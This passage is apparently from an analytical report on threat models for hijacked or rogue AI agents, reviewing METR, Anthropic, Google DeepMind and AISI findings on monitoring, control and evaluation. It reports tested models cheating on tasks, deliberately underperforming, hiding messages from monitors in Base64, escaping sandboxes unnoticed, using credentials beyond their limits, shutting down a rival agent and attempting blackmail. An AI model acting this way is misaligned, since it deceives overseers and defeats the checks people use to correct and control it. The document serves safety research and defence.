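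Rescorla recommends a stronger assumption, that the model is "maximally malicious". This is practical because engineers can list what an agent's credentials give access to, but can't reliably estimate how the agent will behave. He admits that the capabilities that make an agent useful also make it dangerous, so a company that applied his assumption fully would give its agent almost nothing to do.

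The accounting company's agent edits code that every customer will install, which is hard to reconcile with even the agencies' milder advice. If the company keeps the agent anyway, it can still follow the agencies' more specific recommendations. People should approve any high-impact action, and the system's designers, rather than the agent, should decide which actions qualify. The agent should receive credentials for such actions only when it needs them.

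### Hijacked or rogue?

Suppose the company finds that its agent has sent credentials to an unknown address. A stranger may have injected an instruction, or a thief may have stolen the agent's key and acted in its name. The model may contain a backdoor, or it may be pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. The last possibility is no longer far-fetched. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, with no human directing them.

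Whatever the cause, the company's first response is to isolate the agent and cancel its credentials. If the cause was an injection, the company can then remove the injected text and tighten the agent's permissions. If the model has a backdoor or has gone rogue, every other copy of it is suspect too.

To find the cause, investigators need to know what the agent read, what the model produced and what the tools then did. Microsoft recommends logs that link each action to particular inputs, agents, tools or data sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should not be able to write to the logs, since a hijacked or rogue agent could otherwise remove the evidence. They also want several independent monitoring systems, so investigators can check an agent's reports of its actions against other records.

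The investigators can then repeat the task in an isolated copy of the system, with and without the suspicious text. They need many runs, because the model's output varies. If the agent gives away dummy credentials in 40 of 100 runs with the bug report and in none without it, the report almost certainly played a part.

| Cause | What the logs would probably show | What repeating the task would probably show |
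|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Outside text that asks for the action, shortly before it happens | The behaviour stops without the text, and other models may obey it too |
| Stolen key | An action in the agent's name that matches nothing the model produced | The behaviour doesn't occur |
| Backdoor | A harmless-looking feature that precedes each incident | The behaviour stops without the feature, and unrelated models ignore it |
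| Rogue model | No outside text or user request that explains the action | The behaviour recurs without any outside text |

These signs can mislead. A rogue model might act only when it finds an opportunity, such as a password in a bug report, so removing the report would stop the behaviour even though nobody had planted an instruction. It might also detect that the repetition is a test and behave well. An injected instruction may remain in an agent's stored memory after the original text is removed, making a hijacked agent look rogue until investigators clear the memory too.

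The agent's recorded reasoning can help show whether it was hijacked, particularly if it refers to the stranger's request before the action. But a deceptive model could cite the request as an excuse. The destination of the stolen data is a useful clue that doesn't depend on the model's account. An address that belongs to a known criminal group suggests a hijacking, but an unknown address doesn't rule one out. Nor does an attempt by the model to copy its own weights, since it may be acting for a thief who wants them.

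## How is a threat model for a rogue AI built?

Shah and colleagues propose that developers treat an AI model much like an "untrusted insider", an employee with legitimate access who may turn against the organisation. Banks and intelligence services know this threat well. The proposal is meant as a second line of defence, in case training fails to give the model the goals its developer wanted.

For the accounting company, this means giving the coding agent its own identity and permissions instead of letting it use the engineer's. The agent can access only what its task requires, and the company logs its actions and checks them for unusual patterns. Shah and colleagues point out that a company can restrict an agent more tightly than a person because the agent's job is narrower. A coding agent might only need permission to read the internet and send data to a few approved sites, while a human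 engineer does too many different things to work within those limits.

The insider approach starts from the rogue administrator, a case Kohnfelder and Garg left outside STRIDE because software alone couldn't deal with it. Shah and colleagues call their thinking about this approach particularly tentative, since hardly anyone had applied these methods to misaligned AI when they wrote in 2025.

### Means, motive and opportunity

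METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, divides the threat into means, motive and opportunity. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applies these headings to the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Means are the harmful actions the agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards.

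METR assessed each company's internal use of AI without waiting for a model's release. Malicious users outside the company can rarely access a model before release, but a rogue model could act as soon as its developer gives it tools. Anthropic, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview to write code and generate data before any customer could use it.

METR assessed AI agents' means using benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It also considered strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to anticipate an adversary, which a rogue agent would need and a technically skilled one may lack. A model could deliberately fail the tests to hide its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. Threat models for malicious users have no equivalent difficulty.

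Opportunity depends on the surroundings as much as on the model. For the coding agent, it depends on what the two keys give access to and whether anyone reads the code before customers install it. Shah and colleagues suggest testing this with a "control evaluation", which resembles developers' red-teaming for misuse. The red team prompts or retrains the model to attempt a harmless substitute for the real harm, then sees how far it gets. Because the red team supplies the motive, the test measures only means and opportunity.

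Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Mythos Preview, reduces the three headings to two probabilities. The model must attempt the harmful action, and the attempt must succeed:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

The second factor has to describe the attempts the model would actually make, because an average over all its tasks can be badly misleading. Suppose the coding agent carries out 1,000 tasks, and in ten of them a harmful change would get past every check. If the agent attempts sabotage in ten tasks at random, it can expect 0.1 successes. If it can recognise those ten vulnerable tasks and attempts sabotage only in them, it succeeds ten times with the same number of attempts.

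This can also happen without planning. Certain situations might both trigger bad behaviour and happen to offer a good opportunity for it, though Anthropic expects such coincidences to be rare.

### Where could a motive come from?

No developer sets out to train a model with a harmful aim, so the threat model for a rogue AI has to explain how training could produce one by accident.

Learned cheating is the best-documented route. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores the agent's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the scoring is flawed, the agent learns to exploit the flaw. Shah and colleagues call this specification gaming and say it is very common. A coding agent, for example, could learn to cheat on its tests.

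Cheating on tests is far less serious than betrayal, but it could spread into more dangerous behaviour. Anthropic distinguishes direct misalignment, in which a model repeats a trick that training rewarded, from emergent misalignment, in which a narrow and perhaps harmless fault leads to different and more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. Shah and colleagues cite an experiment in which some models that had learned minor tricks, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their reward. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called this kind of spread the main way it could foresee dangerous goals arising in the near future, as long as training didn't reward such goals directly.

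A harmful aim can also arise when the scoring is sound. Suppose the coding agent trained only on projects whose tests were correct. "Make the program right" and "make the tests pass" would then have earned the same scores, so training could have instilled either goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when the agent works on a project with bad tests. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent has learned a goal that fits its training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations.

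A more ambitious example is an AI system that helps plan a city. It settles on one layout for every neighbourhood, invents polls that show public support and hides complaints. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan, but it "believes" they would agree if they knew better. Training had sometimes rewarded it for changing people's minds.

The planner's deceptions also illustrate a third source of motive, power as a means to other ends. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more computers, more credentials and fewer people who can interrupt, so a system may seek power without valuing it for its own sake. The argument is weaker for an agent whose goal is to finish a ten-minute task, because power that takes a week to acquire would be useless to it. The strength of this motive therefore depends largely on whether training produces long-term goals.

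To see whether its training tasks encourage power-seeking, Anthropic looks for goals that extend into the wider world and for tasks in which gaining resources or influence would raise the score. In February 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had rated its training environments for such incentives. The model failed to grade a few environments, and none of the others scored above 18 out of 100. Environments with mathematics problems scored highest. A separate check for Mythos Preview also found nothing concerning.

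These checks are useful but limited. Anthropic admits that it has no satisfactory definition of a task narrow enough to be safe, and a Claude model is a questionable source of evidence on whether Claude models might develop bad aims. Anthropic also concedes that rewarding long-term planning could in theory lead to power-seeking, even if every reward was for a harmless result.

Some motives may form before reinforcement learning, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of human text, including many stories and essays about AI systems that turn on their makers. Anthropic believes that behaviour left over from this earlier stage is the root cause of Claude models' attempts at blackmail in tests. Shah and colleagues suggest filtering out text that predicts misaligned AI, in case training on it makes models misaligned. They note that filtering might make models worse at helping with safety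 research.

Shah and colleagues worry most about "deceptive alignment", in which a system pursues a long-term goal that it knows its developers don't share, and deliberately takes power away from people to achieve it. The system behaves well in tests so that its developers won't correct it. Deceptive alignment would require flawed scoring, a wrongly generalised long-term goal and the ability to plan. They consider the ability to plan very likely to develop and flawed scoring hard to avoid. They are much less sure about the long-term goal, which they rate "very unlikely to plausible". As of April 2025, they had seen goals generalise wrongly, but not into long-term ones. People who disagree about rogue AI often agree on the other two conditions, so the long-term goal deserves the most research.

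Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment from context-dependent misalignment. In the first, a model pursues the same dangerous goal across many different situations and hides it in all of them. In the second, the goal appears only in some situations, and the model does nothing elsewhere to advance or conceal it. Coherent misalignment is more dangerous, but context-dependent misalignment may be harder to rule out, because testers would have to try a situation in which the goal appears.

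METR relies mainly on real incidents for evidence of motive, though it also considers how companies train their models. It rates incidents on two scales. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user had allowed, and deceptiveness is what it did to avoid detection. A coding agent that rewrites the tests and says so has overreached without deceiving anyone. METR gives little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment. That seems sensible for estimating how often agents misbehave, although a demonstration can show that a motive is possible.

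### What could a rogue AI do?

The harms in these threat models are mostly ones that an insider at an AI company could cause:

- Rogue deployment is METR's term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. They might stay on the developer's own computers, among thousands of legitimate jobs. METR concluded that agents in early 2026 could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but not highly robust ones.
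- A model that copied out its own weights (self-exfiltration) would need hardware and some way to pay for it, but the developer could no longer simply switch it off.
- Sabotage of safety research can be diffuse or targeted. In the diffuse version, the model does slightly worse work than it could across many projects. In the targeted version, it might falsify the result of one important experiment.
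- A model could influence its successors by hiding a backdoor in the developer's code for them to use, or by slipping examples into the data on which they will train. In simulations by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, models mislabelled transcripts in order to affect what happened later.

In August 2026, Anthropic extended its list beyond the company itself to include the undermining of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments.

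Most of these actions would not hurt anyone at the time, so Anthropic measures their severity indirectly. It prioritizes actions that could raise the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by half or more, for example from 2% to at least 3%. In its February report, Anthropic reasons that raising the likelihood by half adds about half as much expected harm as the original danger. The logic is sound, but nobody could observe such a change or attribute it to one model, whereas a developer can at least count the victims of a malicious user.

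A threat model also has to define which failures count. In February, Anthropic's threat model for sabotage included possible innocent mistakes by an AI in high-stakes work. The April version excluded "honest mistakes" but kept harmful side effects of misaligned actions, intended or not. The later version makes more sense, since honest mistakes need different defences.

The accounting company needs a much shorter list. The model's weights are on the supplier's computers, and the company's two keys would not help anyone steal them. The agent also does no safety research. But it could leave a vulnerability in software that thousands of customers will install, or use the rented test machines for its own purposes.

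### Where the comparison with an employee fails

Banks often require two employees to approve a large payment. Suppose each employee independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The chance that both are corrupt is 1% × 1% = 0.01%. Now suppose two copies of one model approve the payment instead, and the model has a 1% chance of being corrupt. The copies have the same weights and training, so if one is corrupt, the other probably is too. The chance that both are corrupt may be close to 1%, about a hundred times the chance for the employees.

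Most real cases will lie in between. If p is the chance that each is corrupt and r is the correlation between them, then

chance that both are corrupt = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

With p = 1%, a correlation of 0.5 gives about 0.5%. A correlation of 0.1 still gives 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent employees. This matters for a company that asks a different developer's model to check its first model's work, because the two models have probably learned from much of the same text and may share some faults.

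If each of 100 employees independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least one is corrupt is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, but it is practically impossible that all 100 are. If the 100 workers are instead identical copies of one AI, there is a 1% chance that all of them are corrupt and a 99% chance that none is. The expected number of corrupt workers is one in both cases. Organisations are used to the occasional dishonest employee, and most of their safeguards rely on that employee's colleagues being honest.

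Copies of a model do not always act alike, because they work on different tasks and read different things. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden fault, which would appear in one task out of ten. Each of two copies then has a 0.1% chance of misbehaving. Both misbehave one time in 10,000, rather than the one time in a million expected if they were independent, because they either both have the fault or both lack it. A second copy therefore helps more against a context-dependent fault than against a coherent one, but much less than a second person would.

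Shared dispositions also help the defender, because catching one copy misbehaving is a reason to suspect them all, while one dishonest clerk reveals little about the others. The developer can also put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and, unlike a clerk, it won't remember the earlier trials unless someone gives it a memory.

A rogue AI can also work faster than a human saboteur, which leaves less time for someone to notice. If ten copies of the coding agent work around the clock and each produces a change every five minutes, they produce 2,880 changes a day. An engineer who needs ten minutes to check a change can check 48 in an eight-hour day, so the company would need 60 engineers to check them all. It will probably check a sample instead, or have another AI system do the checking, which brings back the problem of correlation.

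Finally, an AI developer shapes the character of the model it later has to trust, whereas an employer hires people whose characters were shaped by others. The developer knows far more about how the model was formed than a background check could reveal about an employee, and it can correct what it dislikes. But its own training mistakes are also the most likely source of any motive the model has to go rogue. If an earlier model helped prepare the training data or judge the results, it may have passed on its faults, and the developer's training records would not be fully independent evidence.

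The threat of retraining is a poor deterrent. A dishonest employee risks losing her salary and perhaps going to prison, which keeps many people honest. A model has no salary or liberty to lose, and although a developer can threaten to retrain or withdraw it, that threat mainly gives a model with its own goal a reason to hide that goal.

### Assume the worst or estimate the likelihood?

A defender can assume the worst case, in which the model does as much harm as it can, or can estimate how likely the model is to try to cause harm. Rescorla takes the worst-case approach and advises treating the model as "maximally malicious". Shah and colleagues describe another example, the "inability" argument that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it were trying to.

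One reason to assume the worst is that a severe harm may allow no second attempt. Shah and colleagues recall that scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, had to use theory to rule out that an explosion would ignite the atmosphere, because they could not test it. Another reason is that evidence about a model's motives comes from the model itself, and a model that behaved well because it was waiting for a better opportunity would look the same as an honest one. A worst-case analysis relies on things that engineers can check, such as permissions, rather than on the model's motives.

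But this approach can become very expensive. If the accounting company believed that its agent was trying as hard as it could to ruin the company, it would hire the 60 engineers or get rid of the agent. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to do harm than good precautions based on plenty of evidence. Inability arguments also fail once models become capable enough, and Shah and colleagues thought in 2025 that this might happen soon. After that, a developer who considers only the worst case would have to treat every strong model as equally dangerous, however well it behaved.

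Developers who estimate likelihoods can treat a model's good behaviour as evidence that it poses less risk. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that people had used its earlier models so widely that a coherent dangerous goal would probably have left warning signs. It reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 resembled those models and so was unlikely to have such a goal either. An alignment assessment had found no evidence of one, and Anthropic thought the model was very unlikely to be able to hide one from such an assessment.

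Much of this argument depends on the model being unable to hide a dangerous goal. Anthropic points out that if a model could hide one for months, the lack of warning signs would be weak evidence that it was safe. It also gave less weight to the comparison with earlier models for Mythos Preview, which was a larger step up in ability than previous releases. This kind of likelihood estimate therefore assumes limits on what the model can do, much as a worst-case argument does, and both become weaker as models improve.

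The two approaches work better together. Dolev and Yao assumed that their saboteur could intercept anything on the network but couldn't break the encryption. A defender can likewise assume that an AI has the worst motives and still measure what it is able to do. This seems right for harms that nobody can undo, such as the escape of a model's weights. For a bad change that the accounting company can reverse the same afternoon, an estimate of how often the agent misbehaves is enough.

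### What the 2026 safety frameworks require

Developers' safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. Until recently, the frameworks dealt mainly with malicious people. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) acknowledged that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly to address human misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 included capability levels for misalignment, but called them exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

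Both companies had firmer provisions by the summer of 2026. Anthropic has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". A system crosses it if people rely on it heavily and it has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Together these must make it plausible that the system could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe through sabotage. The system doesn't need to have shown any inclination towards sabotage.

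Above this threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage. At first, the argument can rest mostly on what the systems cannot do. Later, it would probably have to combine several kinds of support, including limits on access and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it, because future models may be able to detect and manipulate tests. For AI that could automate research, Anthropic recommends a higher standard of evidence, because AI systems might by then have produced much of the analysis behind the safety argument.

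Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a level for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it if it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. Google DeepMind then reviews the risk periodically, including the risk from its own high-risk internal use of the model. It can accept the risk if it judges that its safeguards are adequate or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful propensities.

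The frameworks thus combine the two approaches. Both companies consider the worst case when deciding whether a model needs scrutiny, and likelihoods when deciding whether to keep using it. This is reasonable, but it means that the harder decision rests on the less certain method and is made by the company itself. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new level but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

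Anthropic's published ratings show how such judgements can change. The company rated the risk from misalignment as very low in February 2026, and as very low but higher than before in April. By August it had raised the rating to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### The two adversaries compared

The accounting company has to plan for both adversaries. In the table, the malicious user is one of its own engineers, who wants the coding agent to write a program that steals passwords. The rogue AI is the agent itself, pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

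| | Malicious user | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Familiar, such as money or revenge | Whatever training happened to instil, such as getting its changes accepted at any cost |
| Access | His own account, plus anything he can get the agent to do | Keys to the code and the test machines, which it needs for its work |
| Skill | Varies from person to person, and the agent may supply what he lacks | Much the same in every copy, but the agent might hide some of it in tests |
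| Number | One person, or a few if he can persuade colleagues | Possibly every copy of the model, including those that work for other companies |
| Detectability | His requests are in the logs, although each may look harmless | There is no suspicious request to find, and a harmful change may look like ordinary work |
| Deterrence | He could lose his job or go to prison | It has no job or liberty to lose, and the threat of retraining may encourage it to hide |
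| Available evidence | Many documented cases of misuse, mostly from developers' own reports | Tests, simulations and a smaller number of real incidents, mostly inside AI companies |

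## Do current models fit the rogue AI threat model?

Current models fit parts of the rogue AI threat model. When a task is hard, agents from the leading companies often cheat or exceed their permissions, and some try to hide it. But METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios, and the agents it assessed in early 2026 were bad at the planning and concealment that a lasting rogue deployment requires. Evidence about newer models is harder to interpret because they are more capable and more often suspect they are being tested.

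### Inside four AI companies

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem), and the companies told it how they used and monitored AI internally. It based its assessment on six key facts about the agents' means, motive and opportunity.

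The agents' abilities were very uneven. METR found that when progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, such as recreating a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an adversary. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic's best internal models scored close to chance at telling 16 effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. Models also tried to hide messages from AI monitors by writing in Base64, a standard encoding that the monitors can also read.

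The evidence on motive is also mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* counts 44 documented incidents. Once METR had made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Another model got hold of the answer key and deliberately made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might give it away. All of this behaviour served the task at hand, and METR did not find agents seeking power over a longer period.

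Cheating could still lead to a rogue deployment. In one case, Opus 4.6 was told to use an older model, GPT-3.5, through an account that had no credit left. It noted that only the result would be scored, searched online for a free AI model and used that instead. 80,000 Hours argues that the main reason an agent in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment was to get more computing power to finish a task. If the accounting company's coding agent secretly started extra copies of itself to finish the invoicing work sooner, that would meet METR's definition, although its only goal was to finish the task. This is a real security problem, but a much smaller one than the deceptive alignment that Shah and colleagues worry about most.

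The agents' opportunities depended on how well the companies monitored them. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in words on hard tasks, so a monitor that read their reasoning would probably work. The monitoring systems in use caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied, and it was possible to disable or fool them. David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned Claude and got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors did not have access to his notes, which would have exposed him almost immediately. A model would have had to do the same planning in its chain of thought. Rein estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned model within days, or weeks at most.

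METR therefore thought that small rogue deployments were plausible, but that agents could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. 80,000 Hours leaves out "plausibly" when it reports the finding about small deployments, which makes it sound more certain than METR was. METR also expected its conclusion about large deployments to become less reassuring within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

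The companies had considerable influence over the process. Any of them could withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information, so a fifth company could have taken part and left without readers knowing. They could also redact such information, and METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies, but it stands by its conclusions. These limits probably matter more for the account of the companies' safeguards than for the account of the models' abilities, because METR tested many of the abilities itself but relied partly on what the companies chose to disclose about their safeguards.

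### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In March 2026, it found the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, METR (2026) reviewed another Anthropic report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low.

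Anthropic's August report covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, and raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* attributes the change to the models' behaviour in controlled tests. Mythos 5 gave misleading impressions of how good or complete its work was, and tried to get round the restrictions of test environments. When several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

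Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the new rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some unpublished examples made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

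Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. Their reason for agreeing with the report matters more than the agreement itself, because it rests on the model's lack of capability and so may not hold for the next model.

By November, there were signs that this argument would not hold for much longer. METR, with much wider access, examined what the August report said about automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

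### Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

If developers can no longer argue that their models are incapable of causing harm, they need evidence that the models don't attempt it. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Help Net Security reported in November 2026, look encouraging. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

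The 3.1% rate does not apply to customers' tasks in general, since few customers' systems offer such easy temptations. The figures are useful for comparing models, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% is large. However, Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

In a separate test, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) told a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, to escape from simulated sandboxes. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw its actions but not its reasoning, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16%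 of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

The two results don't conflict, because AISI's test measures capability and Anthropic's measures something closer to inclination. Together they suggest that the model is less inclined to leave its sandbox than Mythos 5 was, but better at it than earlier models when it tries.

Cheating also remains common elsewhere in the industry. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a comparison of four models across 25 scenarios by the security company Gray Swan. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, had the highest rate of cheating (62.8%), followed by Grok 4.7 from xAI (50.9%). The rates were far lower for Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%). Twenty-five scenarios are too few to conclude much from the difference between Claude and Astra, but chance can hardly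 explain the gap between them and the other two.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose the accounting company gives its coding agent 1,000 test tasks and finds no sabotage. If the agent sabotages a share p of its tasks, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The highest value it can't reject is the solution of

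(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

With 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.3%. The true rate may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 0.3%, and at 0.3% an agent would sabotage 3,000 of a million tasks. If the company then gives the agent a million real tasks and still finds no sabotage, the bound falls to three in a million. That is much better evidence, but the company gets it only after taking the risk.

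The formula assumes that the company notices every act of sabotage. If its checks catch only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. This is a serious problem for a threat model in which the adversary hides what it does.

It also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations that matter. The company may learn little more from a thousand variations on 20 scenarios than from the 20 scenarios themselves. Anthropic's search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems illustrates both difficulties. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts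 of many kinds and found no others as severe.

Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is far lower mainly because most of the added transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to break into anything. Even the first rate is hard to generalise from, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a configuration error had left the simulation connected to the internet. A different error at another company might lead to a very different rate.

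### When the model suspects a test

The most serious problem with drawing conclusions from test results is that the model may behave differently because it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in pre-release testing, Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Suppose the coding agent behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested, and it suspects this in 96% of the company's 1,000 trials. Only the other 40 trials show what the agent does when it thinks the task is real. The upper bound on the sabotage rate for such tasks rises from 0.3% to 3/40, or 7.5%, which would allow 75,000 acts of sabotage in a million tasks. If the agent suspected a test in every trial, the company would learn nothing about its behaviour elsewhere, however many trials it ran.

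This is a worst case, because a model can consider that it might be being tested without believing that it is, or believe it without acting differently. Anthropic tries to measure whether awareness of a test affected a model's choices by inspecting its internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found strong signs of such an effect in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because without such an estimate nobody can tell whether the fall from 39% to 3.1% overstates the improvement.

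Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen that tested whether six OpenAI models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real programming work. Surprisingly, all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, their reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

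The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. Those that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting prompt injection did so only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a malicious instruction. So the models may have been trying to do well but misunderstood what was being tested. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample, but the study shows that awareness of a test can make a model look worse as well as better.

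OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, however, Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and reasons that a new model that only matches its predecessor's scores is in effect doing worse. Anthropic concedes part of this point in its risk report. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that, according to the risk report, models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and might deliberately underperform to win release or lighter monitoring.

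One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them, while another model imitates the tools' responses. An inconsistency in an imitated response can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. OpenAI also has "auditor" agents search for failures, changing the task each time based on what the model does. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost ones without telling the user. These searches can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is, because the auditors choose the situations most likely to produce one. For the same reason, the 3/n formula doesn't apply to their results.

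### Can monitors still follow the reasoning?

If tests before release prove less, safety depends more on monitoring afterwards. In early 2026, METR found that models had to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, which was reassuring because a monitor could read it. By December this was less true. AISI tested how well models could solve mathematics problems without writing any working. 凤凰网 (ifeng.com) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, while the previous best model managed only six-minute problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, written for AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

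OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could evade monitors that read its chain of thought. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, and it saw no sign that the model hid reasoning inside innocent-looking text. The model also violated security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, OpenAI called the decline in monitorability serious, according to Axios, and said it might have to extend its monitoring to the model's internal activity. Its later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better at evading such monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of recognising tests.

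AISI also found that this ability has limits. When asked to keep a particular subject out of their written reasoning, recent models did better than older ones but still struggled once the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. A long and complicated plot would therefore be harder to hide than a single bad act. But one concealed flaw in the invoicing code would be enough to harm the accounting company.

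### Do the tests exaggerate the danger?

Some sceptics think that the tests make models look more dangerous than they are. Tests designed to tempt a model are unusual situations, and a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may see no harm in attacking them, just as a person sees no harm in attacking things in a video game. Anthropic once made a similar argument about Claude's break-ins. According to criticism reproduced by thezvi, the company told Congress that the break-ins were best understood as the result of a configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim.

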